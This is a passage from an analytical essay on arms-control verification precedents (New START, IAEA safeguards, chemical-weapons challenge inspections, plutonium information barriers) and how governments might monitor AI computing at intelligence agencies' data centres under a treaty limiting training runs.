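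Other states can withdraw material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel. The state has to tell the IAEA the amount and composition of the material, and safeguards resume when it returns to peaceful use. But under the standard agreement the IAEA can't demand "classified knowledge of the military activity". No state had used the withdrawal clause by 2025, though Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, were negotiating with the IAEA about how it would work. Outside estimates put several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium in one American submarine, and the IAEA assumes that about 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb.

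An intelligence agency would probably ask for a similar arrangement, in which inspectors knew how many chips went into a site exempt from inspection but not what the chips were used for. That would be riskier with chips than with uranium, because chips can be switched to forbidden work without leaving the building. To make a bomb from submarine fuel, a navy would have to take the submarine out of service, open the reactor and process the fuel, which other countries might notice.

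### Counting missiles under New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, opened far more secret places to inspection. The United States and Russia inspected each other, so the inspectors weren't neutral. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

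New START's negotiators chose counting rules that inspectors could check. The United States and Russia counted the warheads on each missile, rather than assuming a fixed number for each missile type as an earlier treaty had. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because bombers normally have no nuclear weapons on board for inspectors to see. The treaty did not limit or track warheads in storage, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

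Under New START, each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases for deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots and repair shops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the hosts at a missile base told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover its warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them.

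The formula for sampling racks also works for missiles. If 5% of them carried extra warheads, ten random checks a year would have a 40% chance of finding one in the first year and a 92% chance over five years. Some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases, so the real chances were lower. But a country planning to cheat couldn't know which missile the inspectors would pick, and satellites might also reveal the cheating.

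The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* specifies the inspectors' equipment down to ten torches and two pocket calculators. The host could examine everything the inspectors brought and impound any item that could do something unrelated to the inspection. If inspectors wanted a photograph, their escort took it with the host's camera, from an angle they had agreed together. The inspectors could bring their own neutron detectors, of a type both countries had agreed.

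The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in the first year, and together they exchanged 1,800 notifications about their forces, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *New START*. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (TRT World, *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*, 2026). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States followed.

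New START, the most successful recent model for inspecting secret bases, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

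### Managed access

Chemical plants are harder to inspect than missile bases, because a plant that makes pesticides might also be able to make nerve agents, and it may have unrelated trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including military sites. An international body in The Hague sends the inspectors. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice and can't refuse, but it can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. Three-quarters of the body's executive council can stop an inspection they consider abusive.

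Under rules called managed access, the host can protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it keeps inspectors out of an area, it has to try to satisfy them in another way.

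Logging off the computers works well at a chemical plant because the inspectors are looking for chemicals. In an agency's computer hall, it would protect the intercepts and still let inspectors count the machines, but they would learn nothing about what the machines normally do. There is also little experience of using managed access with a state that has something to hide, because no member is known to have ever demanded a challenge inspection.

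Britain and Norway have tested managed access at mock nuclear weapons sites. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011) describes an exercise in which Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb and Britain played a foreign state sending inspectors. The hosts made the inspectors change their clothes and walk through a metal detector, escorted them everywhere, covered sensitive objects and gave them numbered notepads. In December 2010 the two countries swapped roles, used more realistic security and concluded that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security facility.

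The exercises also showed that preparing for a visit took a great deal of work, that visits would seriously disrupt normal operations, and that safety rules often restricted the inspectors more than secrecy did. The hosts had to consider what inspectors could work out by combining facts that were harmless separately. An agency would have the same worry if inspectors saw its chip count, cooling equipment and network cables on one visit.

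### A device that answers yes or no

Covers are enough when inspectors only need to count warheads, but they don't help inspectors check whether a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted to put surplus weapons plutonium under permanent monitoring, including pieces whose shape or composition was still secret. The Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative* notes that normal safeguards aren't designed for material still tied to a weapons programme.

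Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, reported that every known measurement method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The NPT also forbids nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, so they couldn't have shown inspectors that data even if they trusted them. The three parties settled on an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no.

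Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design. The host puts the container in a shielded chamber with two kinds of radiation detector, and the device answers three questions:

| Question | What the device measures | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Is there plutonium? | Gamma rays at energies typical of plutonium | The rest of the gamma-ray spectrum |
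| Is it weapons-grade? | Whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 | The exact ratio |
| Is there more than an agreed amount? | Neutrons released together, combined with the ratio | The exact mass |

Weapons plutonium is generally at least 93% plutonium-239, which means a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of about 0.075 or less. To find the mass, the device needs both its neutron and gamma-ray detectors. Plutonium-240 gives off most of the neutrons, so the neutron count shows how much of it is present. If there are 120 grams, and the gamma rays show that it makes up 6% of the plutonium, the container holds 2 kilograms of plutonium. The parties hadn't agreed a threshold, but if it were 1 kilogram, the inspector would see the same green light for this container as for one holding 4 kilograms.

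The host could trust the device because secret data had almost no way out. The shielding blocked electronic signals, the computers had no hard drives, and the measurements stayed in memory that lost its contents when the power was cut. The only controls were simple switches. If anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit shut off the power.

The inspectors could trust the device because they could test it on plutonium that wasn't secret. In "open mode" they saw all the data and could check that the device's lights were correct. For secret objects, the device ran in "secure mode" with the same detectors and computers. The circuit that controlled the mode sent them no signal apart from their power supply, so it would be difficult to rig them to give correct results only during tests. The IAEA was also to have reference samples, some that should pass and some that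 should fail.

But the parties never fully solved the problem of trust. The host had to build each device in its own country and certify it, and Shea said its "most challenging" task was convincing the IAEA that such a device was genuine. Mayhew notes that if the IAEA had supplied the device, the host would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might not have returned it. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. Early American prototypes also developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers couldn't see the data they needed to find the cause.

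The American and Russian governments declared the study complete in 2002, before the IAEA had checked any weapons plutonium under it. Scientists carried on, and Smith reports in *AVNG* that a Russian weapons laboratory built a version with American money. They demonstrated it in 2009 and satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to approve it.

Britain and Norway made a simpler barrier from cheap commercial parts. Each country built a copy of the same design, which showed a green or red light, and they tested it with radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. In the 2010 exercise, the host supplied and operated the equipment but let inspectors select items at random and examine them, according to the UK government (2012). Random selection can make a host's own equipment much more credible. Suppose the host brings ten identical devices, and the inspectors choose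 one for the measurement and take others apart. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have only a one in ten chance of choosing it for the measurement. If the host has rigged all ten, any device the inspectors take apart may expose the fraud.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

None of these methods proves that an object the host presents as a warhead is one. Høibråten calls this the "initialisation problem". A container may hold the right amount of weapons-grade plutonium without holding a weapon. Inspectors could compare the object with a warhead they trust to be genuine, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile, but an ordinary comparison would reveal the warhead's design.

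In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round this, based on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for convincing somebody that a statement is true without telling them anything else. The host sends neutrons through the warhead towards a row of detectors. The number reaching each detector depends on the warhead's design, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern.

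Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 for every detector. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, the host preloads that detector with 700. After the measurement, every detector reads about 1,000, with random variation of about 30, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the same detector, that detector reads about 1,150.

A dishonest host might load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares one set of detectors for the trusted warhead and another for the object under test, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on each. A host that has tailored one set to a fake has at most an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping it through ten rounds. Researchers at Princeton tested the idea in 2016 with metal cubes in place of warheads.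 Their detectors recorded neutrons as visible bubbles, so nobody had to trust hidden electronics. No government has yet used the method under a treaty. Researchers have suggested related proofs for AI chips, though measuring a computation is very different from measuring a warhead.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited some of the suspicious sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not scientific findings. The Soviet side also feared that inspectors would spy.

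The governments left underground tests out of the treaty they signed later that year, and went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. Other disagreements remained, so a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the full ban. But the tests they gave up on banning were exactly the ones that needed inspectors.

Opponents of a test ban could also point to real gaps. A country might muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and nobody knew how practical that was. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, because almost any limit on training will leave some way to cheat that opponents can call a fatal flaw. Engineers can estimate how likely inspectors are to find a hidden training run, but they can't decide how likely is good enough.

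Scientists from many countries later spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions from a distance. The resulting network has about 300 sensor stations, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The network supports a complete ban on nuclear tests, which was agreed in 1996 but has still not entered into force.

### Espionage in Iraq

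After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. Most of the UN inspectors were on loan from governments. Iraq hid weapons and documents, so the inspectors accepted help from several intelligence services and began listening to Iraqi security forces' radio communications to find out what Iraq was moving.

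In 1999 the Washington Post reported that engineers working on the UN inspectors' remote cameras in Iraq had hidden equipment in the relay towers to intercept Iraqi military communications for American intelligence, without the UN's knowledge. Iraq had said for years that the inspections were a cover for spying, but the accusation had been easy to dismiss because Iraq had repeatedly lied about its weapons.

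The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and their inspectorate never returned. The Security Council replaced it with one that employed its own staff. The new head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but gave them nothing in return.

Governments still fear that inspectors will spy on them. In 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iranian officials accused the agency of leaking information to Iran's enemies. The Iraq case doesn't prove such accusations, but it makes them harder to dismiss. Intelligence agencies have particular reason to worry, because they would be tempted to use a camera in a rival's computer hall to spy.

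### Would a computer hall qualify?

Governments have been most willing to open secret sites when inspectors had something to count, each side could inspect the other, both trusted the equipment, and satellites could detect some of what the inspectors missed. Iraq, which had no right to inspect anyone in return, accepted inspectors because it had lost a war, and it obstructed them.

Inspectors could count commercial AI chips about as easily as missiles, but not custom code-breaking machines, whose number is secret. A count of commercial chips wouldn't show what they were being used for. Daley, drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, places AI clusters between missile silos, which are distinctive and easy to see, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

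Reciprocity is harder to achieve. The United States and Russia had similar numbers of long-range weapons, so each learned about as much as it gave away. Outsiders don't know whether the NSA and its Chinese counterpart are as evenly matched, and a country that thinks it has a lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they moved on to long-range ones. Governments could similarly start with commercial data centres, which are less sensitive, and leave the intelligence agencies' data centres for later.

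Counting racks takes hardly any equipment. Developing a device that checks what chips are doing would take much more work. Experts on the Trilateral Initiative began work on their information barrier in December 1997 and demonstrated the finished system in 2009, even though they were using detectors that the IAEA already understood to answer just three questions about plutonium. AI chips change every year or two, so a device designed for one model might be out of date before both sides had approved it.

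Satellites would help less than they do with missiles, because they can't distinguish an agency's rented server racks from others in the same commercial building. Undeclared sites are also a problem. Baker found that early nuclear safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's before 1991. The IAEA later gained stronger powers to investigate suspicions, often after tips from national intelligence agencies.

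A visit to count commercial chips at a declared hall would therefore come closest to meeting the conditions, as long as both countries had halls to open. Inspecting code-breaking machines or an agency's actual AI work would be further from meeting them.

### What the agencies would gain

Inspections would also give intelligence agencies information they can't get from satellites, which can photograph a missile silo but can't count the warheads under the missile's nose cone. While inspections continued, American officials could check Russia's figures directly. In 2024, with no inspections or data exchanges, the State Department could say only that Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have gone slightly over it.

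After inspectors left Iraq, the United States got little new information from inside the country, and its intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors led by Hans Blix returned that November and found none, but the United States invaded before they had finished.

China publishes far less about its intelligence spending and facilities than the United States does, so American agencies might learn more than they revealed by exchanging inspections of ordinary AI halls. The NSA might still judge its code-breaking advantage more valuable than anything it could learn in China, and exclude its code-breaking machines from the exchange. Better AI would increase both what each side learned and what it revealed, as Daley warns, because analysts could combine a few harmless-looking figures from an inspection with satellite pictures, job advertisements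 and shipping records. They could also store the figures until a later model could extract more from them.

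## Designing compute monitoring that an intelligence agency could accept

Under an agreement to limit AI, inspectors have to establish how many commercial chips are in an intelligence agency's declared data hall, what those chips are doing, and that the agency has no others. Researchers have been working out ways to do this since about 2023, mostly for companies' data centres. Few discuss secret sites at any length, although a secret site is the obvious place to break an agreement.

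### What a draft treaty would ask of an agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until they know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The limits are deliberately low, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, exceeded them with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

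The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The group would have to be in a declared building. Its owner would have to register the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

An intelligence agency would reach the approval threshold almost at once. If it adapted the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier by training it on intercepts, at six FLOP per parameter for each token, the run would reach 10^22 FLOP after about 17 billion tokens. An agency that takes in a billion messages a day collects that many tokens in 48 minutes, and enough to exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit in eight hours. The treaty's staff would also have supervised access to all the training data, which a signals intelligence agency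 is very unlikely to accept for intercepts.

### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four claims that inspectors have to check: the declared work happened as the owner says, that work obeys the rules, the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and nobody has a hidden data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would pick whichever claim was hardest to check, so strong evidence for three of them doesn't make up for weak evidence for the fourth. The paper's methods are meant to catch work that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months, not small jobs.

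They describe six kinds of evidence that could each cover all four claims: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the links between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. After interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that the methods relying on people could give some assurance with little preparation. States could probably evade the technical methods until engineers had done much more work on them.

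*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including two from MIRI, the one by Baker and colleagues, and a 2025 report by Harack and others for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten read the Oxford report as relying on cryptographic proof that a training run happened as declared, without requiring inspectors to re-run jobs. Only MIRI's draft treaty would gather chips into monitored buildings.

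### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how soon governments could use them. Of the six meant to verify a claim, only physical inspection is rated ready now. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work also says inspectors could start almost immediately. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites arms-control visits as a precedent. The supporting equipment is also familiar, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

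Attestation is further off. Nvidia's H100 has a built-in secret key that it uses to sign a statement about the software it has started. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features to test AI confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But a state that has the chip in its own building has far more opportunity to attack it than an ordinary cloud customer. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves evidence.

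Chips could also attest to their location. Servers in several dozen known places would send a chip a challenge and time its reply. Because the reply can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. But an agency's Top Secret cloud isn't connected to the internet, so its chips couldn't reply unless the agency opened an outside link. Inspectors allowed into the hall could check the chips' location in person, without that link.

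Software that monitors chips has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but only when the chips' owners weren't trying to hide the training. Nobody has systematically tested the software against deception.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a tap on every cable between a group of chips and the outside world. The tap records a hash of the data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically reconstruct it. An auditor can later ask for the data behind a particular fingerprint to be sent to a secure facility for checking. The researchers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they haven't built one yet. An agency might accept the fingerprints but object to releasing the data, which could include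 an intercept from a partner service. The checking facility would therefore probably have to be on the agency's own site, and foreigners would have to trust it.

The secure processor beside each AI chip is a more ambitious idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls it a guarantee processor and describes how it could issue receipts showing what data a chip processed and how, even for simulations unrelated to AI. The receipts can't verify a claim that nobody can state precisely, such as that a model is "safe".

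| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty at an intelligence site |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, seals and cameras | Usable now | Cameras may record more than the racks |
| Register of chips | Could exist soon | Custom hardware may be missing from sales records |
| Power meters and satellite images | Usable now for rough estimates | They don't show what the power is for |
| Attestation by AI chips | On sale, but not proven against states | Custom chips may lack it |
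| Recognising kinds of work from outside | Works when owners cooperate | Inspectors need samples of secret jobs to learn from |
| Taps that record fingerprints | Design only | A later check needs the original data |
| Re-running declared jobs | Proposed | Somebody outside the agency must see the inputs |
| Guarantee processors and FLOP meters | Proposed, with years of research to do | The agency must trust foreign-approved hardware beside its chips |

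### What the proposals say about secret sites

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and armed forces to resist monitoring. Their draft therefore lets the treaty's technical body treat sensitive sites differently, with more automated checks, less access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. They recognise that an agency may have a large data centre unrelated to AI, but they still want someone to verify that it is unrelated. They leave the method to negotiations with the owners and admit that other countries might consider special treatment unfair.

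In an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres beside sensitive military facilities, because inspectors might see secrets that have nothing to do with AI. They also advise keeping AI chips and other large computers in separate buildings, because inspectors can learn little about either from a shared building's total power use. They thought governments could do both within one or two years. The NSA, by contrast, has a high-performance computing centre on its campus at an Army base.

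Most of the proposals also depend on national technical means. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), many states may be satisfied that their own intelligence services can find every relevant military site. Agencies would then help enforce an agreement that also limited their own computers. The MIRI draft forbids countries from deliberately hiding things from other countries' satellites and sensors if this hinders verification. Agencies hide their work for many reasons other than to hinder verification, so negotiators would have to decide which kinds of secrecy counted as a breach.

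Intelligence services would probably miss some sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings housing only 15% of the total, but it was searching only for the largest sites and using public sources. An intelligence service has much better sources, but it would be looking for sites that an adversary is trying to hide.

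### Why custom hardware is the hard case

Sales records are one of the better ways to find AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programmes bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. That is probably true of the Nvidia chips American agencies want to buy for $9 billion, but less likely for custom hardware, which never goes on sale. The NSA once had chips made at its own headquarters. For the most advanced circuits, an agency may have to use one of the few companies able to make them. Inspectors at the factory could then count the chips, but they wouldn't know what the chips were for.

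Inspectors also can't assume that a code-breaking chip has the security features they rely on, because its designers had no reason to include a key that lets foreigners check its software. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners may have to replace insecure AI chips with better ones, but an agency that replaced a code-breaking chip with a standard one would lose its code-breaking machine. Devices outside the chip might help, though Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether such devices could cover every chip without built-in security.

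The hardest part is deciding whether the treaty applies to the machine. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their draft covers any large group of chips that someone could set up to train or run AI. An inspector would normally check for this by studying the machine's design, which is what the agency most needs to hide.

The draft's measure of computing power doesn't solve this. It counts how many times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, adjusted for the length of the numbers. A key-search chip might score close to zero, much as it would in FLOP per second. A chip that attacks public-key ciphers multiplies very large whole numbers, so it might score highly despite being useless for training. The agency would have to reveal the score either way, and a high score would suggest what kind of cipher it was attacking.

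Memory may be a better clue to whether a machine is for AI. AI chips need a great deal of very fast memory, while a machine that tests cipher keys needs little. Almost all of this fast memory comes from three companies. An agency might be able to prove how much memory a machine has without showing its circuits. But some attacks on ciphers also use a lot of memory, so a large amount wouldn't prove that the machine was for AI.

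### How large could an exempt site be?

An agency might prefer an exempt facility with a ceiling on its computing power. The ceiling has to be low enough that the site couldn't complete a forbidden training run:

largest number of chips = training limit ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds available)

A speed of 10^15 FLOP per second is about half an H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers, or 40% of a Blackwell chip's top speed with 16-bit numbers. At that rate per chip, 10,000 chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a day. They would reach the MIRI draft's 10^22 threshold in 17 minutes, its 10^23 limit on further training in under three hours, and its 10^24 limit in 28 hours.

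To stay below 10^24 FLOP for a whole year, the site could have only about 32 chips, less than half of one Blackwell rack. Over two years the number falls to 16, the same as the largest group that the draft leaves unmonitored. An agreement aimed only at much larger models could allow far more:

| Limit on a training run | Chips that could run for a year without reaching it | Power for those chips |
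|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 57 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 570 kilowatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 5.7 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | 57 megawatts |

The power figures assume 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, without cooling.

An exemption under the 10^26 limit would be just large enough for an agency to run a billion messages a day through the model, which takes about 3,000 chips. One under the 10^27 limit would cover a site with the 65 megawatts reported for the NSA's Utah data centre, even if it contained only AI chips. Both would be far too large under the MIRI draft. The roughly 115,000 chips that the agencies might buy for $9 billion would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half hours.

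A ceiling in megawatts could also cover custom hardware. Inspectors would assume that all the power going into a closed hall fed the most efficient AI chips on the market, so the agency wouldn't have to say what hardware was there. Their estimate of the hall's computing power would be too low if the agency had designed AI chips much more efficient than commercial ones.

The ceiling has to apply to all of a country's exempt sites together, since developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. It also has to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection after three years, a ceiling of 3,200 chips would have to fall to about 120. MIRI would slow these efficiency gains by banning much of the research behind them, and agencies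 would have to obey the ban too.

A larger exemption might be safe if the chips couldn't easily be used together to train a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data. The billion messages would need about 4 megabits per second for each group, so a limit of 10 megabits per second would allow text but not large numbers of satellite images.

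Training is different, because the groups usually have to exchange an update for every parameter in the model. For the 100-billion-parameter model, sending this update of about 200 gigabytes would take 44 hours at 10 megabits per second, compared with four seconds over a typical link inside a data centre. The proposal needs only small changes to existing equipment, but it may be less effective against newer training methods, which exchange much less data. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A single group of 128 chips could also reach the MIRI limit by itself in 90 days.

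### Five ways to treat an agency's computers

Negotiators could handle intelligence sites in at least five ways, some of which they could combine.

| Treatment | What the agency reveals | What the other side learns | What doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | Its sites, chips and jobs, and some training data | How much computing it has and what it does with it | Whether there are hidden sites |
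| Exempt facility with a ceiling | The site's location and power supply | The most training it could do there | What it does below the ceiling, and whether there are other sites |
| AI and code-breaking in separate buildings | The number of AI chips, and the size of the closed building | The AI capacity of the open building | Whether the closed building also contains AI chips |
| Cleared nationals certify to a neutral body | Everything, but only to its own country's inspectors | A signed statement that the site obeys the limit | Whether the inspectors were competent and free to tell the truth |
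| Yes-or-no test of a machine | That the machine exists, and the answer | Whether that machine can train large models | Whether the test is sound, and whether there are machines nobody tested |

Full inclusion gives the most assurance but is the option agencies are least likely to accept. It might still suit an agency's unclassified work in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would already be checking other customers' chips.

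The hardest part of monitoring an exempt facility is making sure it stays under its computing-power ceiling. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For up to 13 years, inspectors could stay outside former missile factories and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Guards and a power meter outside a closed hall could work similarly, but AI chips are far smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to examine many more deliveries.

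Separating equipment to simplify inspection also has a precedent in the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which banned intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. An agency could put its commercial AI chips in a building that foreigners may visit and keep its code-breaking machines in a closed one. Moving the hardware would be expensive, and the division may not last, because AI chips may become useful for code-breaking. Once the agency has AI chips in the closed building, that building needs a limit on its computing power too.

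A country's own security-cleared inspectors could check a secret computing site properly. Their certificate could be more convincing if a neutral body chose which racks they opened and when they visited. The United States would still have little reason to trust a Chinese certificate, because the Chinese government would appoint the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes as another source of evidence, and the MIRI draft would offer asylum to people who reported violations. But an intelligence officer who told foreigners about a secret computer would normally be committing a serious crime at home. Governments would have to create a narrow legal exception, and many officers might not trust it.

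A yes-or-no test would be the best solution for custom hardware if it worked, because inspectors could learn what the treaty requires them to know without seeing the design. No such test seems to exist, and it would be harder to build than the information barrier for plutonium, which measures something the host can't easily change. If a computer performs badly on a training test, inspectors can't tell whether it is incapable or its operators have set it up to fail. The test would therefore have to measure physical limits, such as memory and the capacity of the links between chips, and report only whether they were below an agreed level. Many code-breaking machines might pass, but any that failed would have to be handled another way.

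The most promising arrangement combines several of these. Foreign inspectors would count commercial AI chips in an open building, and a closed building would have a power cap set by assuming that all its electricity went to AI chips. Cleared nationals would inspect the closed building and certify what they found, but the other side could know the site's maximum computing capacity without trusting them. The agency would reveal a chip count and a power figure, but no designs, targets or intercepts. This could work with a training limit of around 10^26 FLOP or more. Under MIRI's limit, the closed building could use no more power than half a rack does.

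### Would a major power accept any of this?

The obvious objection to compute monitoring is that no major power would accept it. Even Scher and colleagues say that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough about AI to stop developing it. Intelligence agencies would be among the last to accept limits, and their governments usually listen to them.

MIRI replies that governments would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that they could start with smaller steps. It suggests that the United States and China first make a joint declaration, later exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, and then agree to binding limits. The reports would give the location and capacity of their data centres but would not include the models themselves. Baker and colleagues add that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001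 both led to quick cooperation between governments, even rivals. Baker also notes that nearly all states agreed to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency where their nuclear energy facilities were, despite similar worries about spies and saboteurs, although power stations are much less secret than code-breaking centres.

The objection is convincing against full inclusion and against any foreign device that handles intercepts. It is weaker against disclosing a count of commercial chips and a power figure, since rivals can already estimate a large site's power supply by satellite. A government might accept these two disclosures if it received the same information about its rival. It might also refuse because it didn't want any limits on AI, which no inspection method can change.

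Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. Governments that waited for a disaster before starting would have to rely on visits, seals and whistleblowers for most of a decade. They could begin testing now without opening a real secret site, by filling a mock code-breaking hall with old servers and inviting foreign inspectors to check its limit on computing power. Britain and Norway did something similar with mock nuclear weapons sites.
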